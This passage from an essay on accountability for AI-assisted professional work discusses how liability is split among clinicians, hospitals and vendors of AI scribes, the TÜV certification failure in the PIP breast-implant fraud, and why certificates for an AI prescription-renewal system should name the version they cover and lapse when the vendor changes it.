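The clinician who signs off should answer for errors she could have found in the time available, and for claiming a review she didn't do. The hospital should pay for errors that only a longer review would have caught. It could then recover part of the cost from the vendor if the AI scribe was worse than the vendor had stated. For example, if the vendor promised serious errors in no more than 1% of drafts and the true rate was 5%, it might owe the hospital four-fifths of the losses. The hospital should pay the patient first and argue with the vendor later, so that the patient doesn't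 have to work out who owes what.

This division doesn't help a lawyer who works alone, since nobody else sets the workload. If that lawyer has too many briefs to check, the remedy is to take fewer cases.

### When the institution's certificate is nominal

Institutions can also vouch for work they haven't properly checked. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The maker was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A German court then rejected one patient's claim against TÜV, but a French appeal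 court found TÜV negligent in 2021. European rules now require surprise visits to makers of medical devices, including makers of software like ChestLink.

TÜV's customer was the company it was checking. Utah's first results have a similar weakness, because Doctronic's own physicians judged Doctronic's AI. The state has since begun an independent review and is adding third-party evaluators to its health pilots, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). By contrast, the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026). California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but these concern developers and their systems, not individual outputs.

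A certificate can also become outdated when the system changes. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be reasonable, but the 91% agreement rate describes the AI before any tuning. The extra approvals would come from requests the AI had refused, and physicians had agreed with 69% of those refusals. If the tuned system approved half of them at random, it would add 14 renewals per 100 requests, about ten of which a physician would have held back.

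An attestation should therefore name the version of the system it covers and lapse when the vendor changes the system, unless the change is minor and the institution agreed to it in advance. The lease firm could run each new version on its 1,000 test leases before using it. The firm would need to replace some of the leases regularly, or the developers could end up tuning the system to the test.
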